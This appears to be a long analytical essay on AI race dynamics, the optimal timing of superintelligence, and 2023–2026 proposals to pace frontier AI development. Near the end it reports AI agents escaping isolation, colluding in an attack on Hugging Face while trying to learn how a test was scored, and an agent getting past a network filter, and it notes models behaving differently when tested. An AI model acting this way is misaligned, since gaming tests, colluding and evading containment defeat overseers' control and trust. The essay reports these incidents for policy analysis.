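Most of these models treat the decision to race as a single choice, though real competitors can see that a rival has sped up and respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, which is slower than a company's maximum speed of AI development. While the more advanced company's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both companies' profits, and that risk can rise as the gap widens. A company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

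If the risk of disaster is low enough, the companies cannot sustain permanent pacing, which means keeping AI capabilities in step with safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, both pacing and an all-out race are stable. If the risk is high enough, pacing remains stable but an all-out race does not, because a company gains by slowing down even if its rival never will. In one example, safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development, a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and the risk is the same however far AI gets ahead of safety research. If one unit of time is a year, the boundaries between these three cases are annual disaster rates of 0.5 and 1. These rates are extremely high because the example assumes extremely fast profit growth.

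If safety research speeds up to 80% of the maximum, the boundaries fall to 0.2 and 0.4. Faster safety research therefore makes pacing easier to sustain, because companies that keep in step with it give up less growth. Stafford and colleagues found that safety research could backfire by making states willing to deploy something dangerous. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research lets companies advance without any risk.

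Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a company can hide a new model for several months before releasing it, it can build a lead before its rival notices and responds, so cheating is more attractive. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing lasts only if the rival can notice and respond quickly enough.

This result is compatible with that of Armstrong and colleagues because the two models concern different uses of information. In the older model, a team learns how strong its rivals are before making its only choice, and a close race leads it to take less care over safety. In the newer one, a company learns whether its rival is keeping to a slow pace and can retaliate if it isn't. An ideal inspection system would confirm that a rival was going slowly without revealing exactly how far ahead or behind it was. This is difficult because the same evidence often reveals both.

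### What a lead buys

Many people who want their own country to stay ahead say that a clear leader can be more cautious than a state in a close race. A model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this claim. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader has safety *s* and a lead of Δ, the next team must cut its own safety to *s* − Δ to draw level, so winning is worth *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity. The leader can add precautions until these two values are equal, which happens when *s* = Δ/*e*. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6.

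The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give a similar result. Suppose again that the winner takes everything and luck matters little, and that one state has a lead of 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 a state gains by racing. The leader will pause even against a racing rival once losing control is about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The laggard will race against a pausing leader until losing control is about 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between those figures, the leader pauses and the laggard races, and the chance of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both race. The lead reduces the risk, but much of what remains is outside the leader's control.

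How the leader got ahead also matters, because its methods can make the rival more hostile. If export controls lengthen a lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety level falls from 0.6 to 0.5. A country that gains its lead by racing has also run the risks of racing by the time it is ahead.

A leader also has to know that it is ahead and decide to use the extra time. The United States didn't slow the Manhattan Project even after learning how far behind Germany was. A leader that stops to test its systems could reduce the danger further by promising its rival a share of the benefits. In the two-state game, raising the value of losing from 0 to 60 was enough to make mutual caution stable. But the rival has to believe that the leader will keep its promise after winning, which is a commitment problem.

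### What the models leave out

In these models, each state is a single player, but private companies build most advanced AI. An American company's closest competitor is often another American company, so a large national lead over China may not make any of these companies feel safe enough to slow down. The government could impose common rules or ask the companies to merge, but these models offer little insight into whether it would succeed. Fudenberg and Koh model companies, but they leave out governments, which could punish a company for racing or order it to race.

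Domestic politics also changes what a government wants. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president faces an election every four years. A leader who will get credit for a breakthrough next year, and expects to be out of office when its dangers appear, may race when the country would do better to wait. But fear of blame for an accident might make some leaders more careful than the models predict.

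Most of the models also have one finish line and represent a lead as a single number. In reality, one country may have the best AI models while another has more factories, electricity or military robots. Each may believe it is behind in something essential. But losing one part of the competition need not be fatal, so the prize for finishing first is smaller. It is unclear whether the overall effect is more caution or less.

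The model's most serious omission may be disagreement about the risk. In the two-state game where losing is worth 60, both governments believed a lone racer had a 30% chance of causing a disaster. If one instead believes the chance is 27%, it expects 73 from racing alone and 72 from mutual caution, so it races. The other still believes the original figures, but it does better by racing too once it expects its rival to race. A difference of three percentage points is enough to end the cooperation, and experts disagree about the risks of AI by far more.

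## How much delay is worth having

Two rivals who trusted each other enough to slow down would still have to agree on how long to wait. Waiting gives researchers time to make a technology safer, but it also postpones the benefits and leaves everyone exposed to other dangers, including war. The best delay depends mostly on whose lives count and how dangerous it is to wait.

### If everyone who might ever live counts

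Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins with an apparent argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about ten trillion stars. If a future civilization could support ten billion people around each star, every second of delay in settling them would prevent more than ten trillion possible lives.

On the total view, which judges a future by adding up the well-being of everyone who ever lives in it, this is a huge loss. But extinction would lose the whole future, not just a few seconds of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one percent of a billion years is ten million years. Bostrom therefore concludes that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a hundred million.

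Bostrom thinks this conclusion also holds for many people who aren't utilitarians, and that it survives some discounting of the future, but it does not survive much. Someone who discounts the future at a constant 1% a year values all of it at about 100 years of the present, so cutting the risk by a percentage point is worth only one year of delay. A permanent risk has a similar effect, as the philosopher David Thorstad has argued. If humanity will always face a 0.1% annual chance of extinction, it can expect to last about 1,000 years, and a percentage point is worth about ten years. The case for enormous delays therefore depends on the risk eventually falling almost to zero. Even with a 1,000-year future, though, a five-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than half a percentage point.

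### If the people alive now count most

On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad because of what it does to the people it kills, not because it prevents other people from being born. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone with this view has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age before the technology's benefits arrive. Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate this balance in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

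Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die soon. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at once is then better than never launching if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any extinction risk below 97%.

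If researchers can reduce the risk first, however, it may be better to wait, even for people who care only about their own survival. These are some of the delays that maximize expected years of life in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
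| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only if the initial risk is high and safety work progresses at a moderate pace. A long delay is unnecessary if researchers can finish most of the work quickly, and if progress is very slow, people die during the delay while safety hardly improves.

The results depend heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, launching at once would be better than never launching only if the risk was below 33%. Under the same assumption, with a risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula would give a best delay of almost 11 years instead of 8 months. He also accepts that waiting decades might be reasonable if ordinary medicine found a way to slow aging, because fewer people would die in the meantime. Even without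 such a breakthrough, the best delay is longer for the young and healthy than for the old and sick.

Bostrom argues that the timing of a pause matters as well as its length. He assumes that risk falls fastest in the first weeks and months after a system is ready to launch, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it to help with safety work. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years. Great-power rivalry could ruin this plan just when a pause would help most. Bostrom worries that nearly finished systems might raise the stakes enough to trigger a major war, which would make the pause itself more dangerous. He also warns that a pause with a national security exemption could push AI work into the military, and that an international agreement could lead to conflict if countries accuse each other of cheating.

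Olle Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, which Häggström finds abhorrent. Bostrom's claims are more modest. He left future generations out of the analysis, and he says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. The models do show that a person can take a large risk of extinction seriously and still reject a long delay without making a factual mistake. But few people care only about those now alive, and giving future people even a little weight can change how much delay is worth having.

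### Transition risk and background risk

Both views can fit into one model. Transition risk is the one-off risk from the arrival of a new technology. Background risk is the yearly risk a society runs while it waits. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, asks when to launch a superintelligence that would end the background risk if it worked. Waiting longer lowers the transition risk but exposes people to more background risk.

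Let *p* be the transition risk today, *r* the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, and *b* the background risk per year. The chance of surviving both a wait of *t* years and the launch is e^(−*bt*) × (1 − *p* × e^(−*rt*)). This chance is highest after a delay of

*T* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*b* + *r*)/*b*]

or with no delay if the formula gives zero or less. At that point, the transition risk has fallen to *b*/(*b* + *r*), and another year of safety work would gain no more than another year of waiting would lose.

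Suppose, with invented numbers, that the transition risk is 20% today and decays at a continuous rate of 10% a year.

| Background risk per year | Best delay | Transition risk at launch | Chance of survival | Chance of survival after waiting 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 14 years | 5% | 89% | 89% |
| 1.5% | 4 years | 13% | 82% | 77% |
| 2.5% | None | 20% | 80% | 67% |

A delay that is right when background risk is low can be worse than no delay when it is high. At a background risk of 1.5%, waiting 14 years gives a lower chance of survival than launching immediately, which gives 80%. The bottom row also helps explain why Bostrom's delays are short. Someone with 40 years left to live has about a 2.5% chance of dying each year, and on a person-affecting view that counts as part of the background risk. On the total view, only the risk to humanity's whole future counts, and that is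 probably much lower.

War matters because it is part of the background risk. Suppose the background risk is 1.5% a year and war accounts for one percentage point of it. A lasting peace would lower it to 0.5%. If people still waited only four years, their chance of survival would rise from 82% to 85%, because those four years would be safer. The lower risk would also make it worth waiting fourteen years, which would raise their chance of survival to 89%. So about half of the benefit of peace comes from the extra time it allows for safety work.

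One percentage point is a lot to attribute to war, since many great-power wars would not be existential catastrophes. If there were a 1% chance of war each year and a 10% chance that a war would permanently ruin humanity's prospects, war would contribute only 0.1 points. Removing that from a background risk of 0.5% would lengthen the best delay by about two years, from 14 to 16. Peace would still make waiting safer, but by much less than if war contributed a full point.

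The model also assumes that the new technology would end the background risk. If superintelligence removed only a third of a 1.5% background risk, the delay that maximizes humanity's expected remaining years would be about 15 years, not 4. This assumption is an important weakness in arguments that superintelligence must come soon to save us from war, because two hostile states that both have it may still be able to destroy each other.

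A government may also care more about its own survival than about humanity's. Binder points out that such a government faces a higher background risk, because a nuclear war could destroy it without killing everyone. If the transition risk again starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and the background risk to humanity is 0.1% a year, the best delay is 30 years, by which time the transition risk is 1%. A government that sees a 1% annual chance of its own destruction would launch after 8 years, when the transition risk is still 9%. Reducing the threat of war would therefore also bring the government's interests closer to humanity's.

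### Three economic models

Economists have studied the same problem with more detailed models, and they get very different answers. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) considers an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year that people use it. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. The expected loss of life from another year of AI is therefore equivalent to 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10% gain from growth, so the risk is worth taking. As people get richer, they value life more relative to consumption, and they should switch the AI off when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

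How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, people should run the AI for 40 years. They either become 55 times richer or, with a probability of about one in three, go extinct. If well-being instead has an upper limit, they should stop much sooner. In a standard version of this case, where the value of an extra dollar falls by three quarters each time income doubles, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year, they shouldn't start at all under either assumption, since 2% × 6 is more than 10%.

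In Jones's second model, AI carries a single risk of extinction at the start. Under the cautious version of well-being, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth, and even infinite consumption justifies only 7.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk for 10% growth rises to 29%, because a longer life doesn't run into the upper limit on well-being as extra income does. Bostrom's tolerance for risk also comes from longer lives. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find that people should accept very little existential risk if the value of extra consumption falls quickly.

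Jones compares using AI with giving it up, so his limits are the most risk worth accepting when waiting cannot reduce it. They do not imply that people should launch as soon as the risk falls below the limit, and Jones says it may be best to delay until further safety work no longer helps. Houlden (2024) added the option of pausing to the model. After correcting an error in his code in 2025, he found that some pause was worthwhile in certain cases.

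Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, question whether halting technological development is safe. If dangerous technologies already exist, a society that stops developing new ones still runs the risks of the old ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a society must pass through a stage of development that carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year. If the stage lasts 40 years, the total risk is about 18%. If development goes twice as fast, the total risk falls to about 10%.

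Growth can also reduce risk by making people richer. As in Jones's model, rich people gain little from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they are willing to spend more on safety. Risk may therefore rise at first and later fall. Some types of pollution have followed this pattern, which economists call a Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that total risk is typically lowest at a positive, and possibly high, rate of technological growth.

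This is a strong objection to halting all technological progress, but a much weaker objection to delaying AI. According to Goff (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat the risks of living at a given level of technology separately from the risks of inventing something new. Hurrying shortens exposure to the first type of risk, but it doesn't let people skip any inventions, and it may make each one more dangerous by leaving less time to prepare. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) accept that acceleration can raise the total risk if it contributes to the danger directly, or if governments make extreme mistakes.

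Rivalry weakens their argument further. In a 2019 forum discussion of an earlier version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that states may spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however rich they are. Individuals may buy more safety as their incomes rise, but a rich government that fears its neighbor may buy more missiles. If so, growth alone will not bring the later fall in risk, because the great powers will first have to become less afraid of each other.

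Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a new technology makes each industry that adopts it more productive, but it might cause a disaster. Society learns more about the danger over time. If the disaster happens, some industries cannot go back to the old technology. Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should start slowly and speed up as people become more confident that the technology is safe. If the damage would be proportional to the gains, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly.

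An invented example shows why irreversible harm matters. Ten industries could each gain 1 from a new technology in its first year, but there is a 20% chance that it has a hidden flaw, which would show up during that year. Any industry that adopts a flawed technology loses 8 because it cannot switch back. If all ten adopt immediately, they gain 10 but expect to lose 16. If one goes first, it gains 1 and expects to lose 1.6, and the other nine can adopt safely a year later if no flaw has appeared. If industries could switch back without loss, all ten should adopt immediately. Doubling both the gains and the damage would double the expected net loss from immediate adoption, so greater benefits alone are not a reason to hurry.

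The two papers disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about where the danger comes from. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that people are already in danger and that progress can get them out, while Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology is safe and that people learn by waiting. Both could be right about AI if the best policy were to develop it quickly and adopt it slowly, which is close to Bostrom's advice. But rivalry makes that combination difficult, because a government with a finished system that could strengthen its army will find it very hard to leave it unused while a rival catches up.

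### Changing the order instead of the speed

Instead of choosing between growth and delay, a society could spend a larger share of its resources on safety and keep growing at the same rate, as a commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested. Differential technological development, which puts protective technologies first, applies this idea to invention.

In a 2022 paper, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues described three ways one technology can reduce the risk from another. It can make the dangerous technology safer, as better methods of controlling AI would. It can defend against the harm, as vaccines do. Or it can replace the dangerous technology, as the substitutes for CFCs did.

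In the earlier example, safety research makes the transition risk fall faster. At a background risk of 1.5%, if the transition risk falls by 20% a year instead of 10%, the chance of survival rises from 82% to 86% and the best delay grows from about four years to five. At a background risk of 2.5%, the same change makes a delay of about three years worthwhile, where before no delay was. Other protective technologies, such as better vaccines, would lower the background risk and so make waiting safer. Safety work and delay therefore often make each other more valuable, although fast enough safety work makes a long delay unnecessary.

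Differential development may also be more practical than a ban. The mathematician John von Neumann thought that prohibiting technology went against the whole ethos of the industrial age. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that even if he was right, a few years of differential development could be very valuable if transformative AI is close.

The main objection is that nobody can tell in advance which technologies will protect people. AI safety researchers helped develop a method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers. It made the models more helpful and less offensive, but it also helped OpenAI turn them into ChatGPT, which set off a commercial race. Conversely, the rockets that threatened cities also launched the spy satellites that disproved the missile gap.

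Even a technology that works as intended can make rivals less cautious, as Stafford and colleagues found in their model of races. In Binder's model, too, a published safety technique that cuts the transition risk from 12% to 8% would persuade the threatened government described above to launch, although humanity would do better to wait. Missile defenses have the same drawback, because a state that feels protected from retaliation may be more willing to attack.

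These cases are a good reason to distrust confident lists of safe and dangerous technologies, but people may still be able to do better than chance. Forecasts are least reliable for general-purpose technologies, which almost any company or army can use, and more reliable for devices that do one thing. A sensor that detects new viruses in sewage, for example, is hard to turn into a weapon, and each great power is safer if its rival has one too.

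## Rules and pauses that slow AI development

Anyone who wants to slow AI development has to choose what to restrict. A company needs chips to train a model, which it then tests, uses in its own research and usually sells. Governments, companies and campaigners have proposed limits at each of these stages, but a determined company could get around any of them.

### What the rules restrict

Limits on computing power apply before a model exists. Engineers measure a training run by its number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, which an inspector can estimate from the number of chips and how long they ran. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed safety rules for developers who train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The proposal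 would impose obligations on these developers rather than ban their training runs. A cap would use the same measure, and either kind of limit would miss more dangerous models as training methods improve. If better methods halve the computing power a model needs each year, one that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take less than 10^25 in three and a half years and be just as dangerous. Anthropic therefore suggested reviewing the threshold every year and eventually replacing it with a measure of capability.

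A cap on training compute might also fail to limit the kind of progress that now worries people most. The Indian Express reported that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic. A cap would still slow companies somewhat, because they gain from larger training runs, but AI that finds better training methods would partly offset the slowdown.

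Capability thresholds depend on what a model can do, regardless of how much computing power went into it. For example, if tests show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, its developer must have particular safeguards in place before going further. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, admitted that many of these "if-then commitments" were vague and poorly justified. He compared them to the first version of a product, released so that the company can find and fix its faults. The tests are the weak point, because a company can choose easy ones or put off hard ones, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

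A waiting period stops a company from using a new model to help build the next one until a fixed time has passed. Researchers can keep using older models in the meantime, so the effect of the wait depends on how much better the new model is. In an invented example, AI capability grows at a rate proportional to the capability of the best model researchers may use. The table shows how long AI capability takes to double in this example.

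| With no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 190 days | 235 days |
| 30 days | 39 days | 72 days |

The 90-day wait matters more as self-improvement gets faster, which is when its supporters most want to slow development, but it does not stop growth. A company could also weaken the rule by describing capability research as safety research, which current proposals exempt, or by building a series of slightly better models so that none counts as a major advance.

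Release delays keep a model from customers but not from the company's own researchers. METR found that unreleased models were behind Anthropic's acceleration. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the summer's AI-driven cyberattacks happened during development and testing, so rules about release could not have prevented them. But a release delay does withhold the model's benefits. The US government imposed one in mid-June 2026, when it restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic saw no way to comply without blocking everyone, and the restriction lasted until 30 June.

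Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* also objects that societies adapt best to gradual improvements, so if regulators hold back several generations of models and then release them together, the sudden jump could cause chaos. While the models are held back, the few people with access would become very powerful. This is a strong argument against withholding models for years, but a weak one against a few weeks of testing followed by release to trusted institutions, which Mint supports.

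Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access, as some bank supervisors do. They don't slow development themselves, but they can check whether a company is keeping its promises. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing often depends on rivals noticing quickly when someone speeds up. Companies can limit what evaluators see or publish. Anthropic, for example, redacted METR's November report, which was separate from the embedded evaluator program. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the missing details could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His concern is reasonable, though also convenient for Anthropic. Evaluators could avoid this problem by showing the evidence to a government agency in confidence.

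### Promises and pauses from 2023 to September 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it and launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year. No major laboratory announced a pause. Anthropic released Claude 2 that July, and Google released Gemini in December. *What's Happening Now*, an online commentary, concludes that the letter got a lot of publicity but essentially didn't slow AI development.

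Amodei compared studying AI's dangers during such a pause to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Other critics expected AI development to catch up in a sudden jump when the pause ended. If the computing power available for one model doubles every six months, and a two-year ban on large training runs leaves chip production unchanged, a company can train a model with 16 times as much computing power as its last one as soon as the ban ends. The company is then almost as far along as it would have been without the ban, and researchers have had no chance to study models of the sizes in between. But a ban would probably also reduce investment in chips. If computing power doubled only once a year during the ban, the first new model would use 4 times as much as the last one, leaving the company about a year behind. A pause can therefore cause both a jump and a delay, depending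 on how much chipmaking and research continue.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It removed that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The race models would predict this from a company that doubts its rivals will stop. It also shows a drawback of Karnofsky's approach, because a company that can easily revise its commitments can also drop them. In June Anthropic proposed a worldwide mechanism to slow or pause AI, provided that the leading laboratories joined and could prove they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine.

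OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after a serious accident. In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. In August, OpenAI announced that it had taken a two-week pause from the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

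On 20 September an agent in another OpenAI training run got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of security incidents, including this one, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed government websites. By the end of November OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. These pauses are good evidence that companies can stop dangerous work quickly without waiting for a law or a treaty. But the companies stopped after things had gone wrong, and they themselves decided when to resume.

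The employee statement *Pacing the Frontier* came out in the same month as the Hugging Face attack. John Schulman, a signatory and the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped that laboratories would start designing the tools for a slowdown before the government got involved. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety and is quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, read the statement as a call not to attach a rocket engine to the car unless the driver can turn the engine off.

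In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, were unsure that the benefits of pacing AI development would outweigh the drawbacks. If pacing became necessary, they would set thresholds for dangerous automated research, then give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest projects into safety work or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. Spreading those benefits would make delay less harmful, because doctors and scientists could make fuller use of the models they already had.

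Amodei's essay of 12 September proposed three steps. Companies would accept embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek coordination with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, as Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) reported. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, said the plan didn't go nearly far enough. He wanted to ban self-improving AI and make companies liable for illegal acts by their systems, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026).

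The second step could break antitrust law, which Amodei acknowledged when he wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support. American law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to delay better products closely resembles one. A safety motive may not protect the laboratories. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding by engineers protected public safety. By November antitrust lawyers were publishing advice on the problem, including *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told laboratories to police themselves without a cartel. A public promise to admit evaluators is much safer legally than an agreement to limit progress, which may be one reason it came first. Congress could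 remove the problem by passing an exemption or imposing the limits itself.

### Amodei's proposal for a law

On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to regulate the companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out his five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they released it. They would also report serious incidents.
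2. A government agency or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block training, internal use or release.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next generation, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
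5. Regulators would block models that crossed set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

The fourth principle is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. Amodei thinks today's models can't do this but may be able to soon. The fifth could be much stricter, and he prefers it to a cap on computing power. But he proposed no thresholds, so it could stop the most advanced research or hardly affect it, depending on which ones the agency chose.

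He described several steps Anthropic had already taken. It moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data, from November to January. It may wait longer if its security and alignment work are not ready. Smaller research projects continue, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. It is moving more than 100 technical employees into safety and related work, on top of the dozens who have already moved. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

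Anthropic's own waiting period is only 14 days. Amodei called it an experiment and said the company might lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. In the table above, a 14-day wait slows the faster loop by less than a third, while a 90-day wait more than doubles its doubling time. A company that waited 90 days while its rivals waited none could lose much of its lead, since American laboratories are often only a few months apart. This risk explains why Anthropic wants a law requiring the longer wait, but the company has not yet accepted the delay it recommends.

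Outsiders also have to take the six-week delay largely on trust because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. The delay is probably real, since the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But the prospectus presented it as a precaution against theft of the model, and Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

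Critics of the essay accused Anthropic of trying to protect its position. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, who fears that companies rich enough to pay for large legal teams will write the rules and shut out newcomers. Amodei had answered a similar charge in August, saying that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage, often by exempting companies below a certain size, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). The exemptions would protect most startups until they reached the frontier, where compliance could be expensive. But if the waiting period covers only models that advance the frontier, it restrains the leader while a close follower catches up, so it would help Anthropic most when Anthropic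 was behind.

Anthropic's lobbying of Congress is a better reason for suspicion. In the fall its lobbyists circulated a draft bill that would have overridden some state AI laws. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote on X that the draft did not attempt the sensible things in Amodei's essay (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft was open to improvement and that the pacing ideas were too new to put into legal language (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The new essay is clearly stronger than the draft. Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules. Bullock suggests writing a strong federal bill based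 on the essay and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

Others think the proposal is too weak even if Anthropic means it. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The waiting-period example supports him, because capability keeps doubling even with a 90-day wait. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that nobody can reliably judge how dangerous a particular model will become, so official approval could make reckless development look safe. Their objection is more serious, because testing and capability thresholds depend on that judgment. A regulator could respond by requiring companies to prove a model is safe, but that rule would amount to a ban if nobody can prove it.

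A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. The ban would avoid case-by-case approval of the most powerful systems, but someone would still have to decide which systems surpass human abilities. Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first.

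### OpenAI's proposal

Hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that people might be unable to control an AI far beyond their understanding, even a perfectly aligned one. They therefore proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which society could relax as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Before crossing each threshold, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. For the first, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the models do, which OpenAI has found harder as models become more capable.

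Altman and Brockman would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower scores are better. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much more useful without crossing a perplexity threshold. Perplexity is also an awkward way to compare AI with people, since even fairly small language models predict the next word better than people do.

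Both companies would require better safeguards as capabilities grow, and Amodei welcomed OpenAI's work on perplexity as a step towards a shared measure. They disagree more about who should decide. Amodei wants regulators with the power to stop a company, while OpenAI relies on common standards among developers and gives governments no specific role. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those details, OpenAI still couldn't be sure its rivals were taking comparable precautions.

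### Whether anything has slowed the field

There is little evidence that any of these pauses slowed AI as a whole. The best measurements of the recent pace come from METR's review of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October and covered the weeks when Amodei first called for a slowdown. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR still found that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that forecast.

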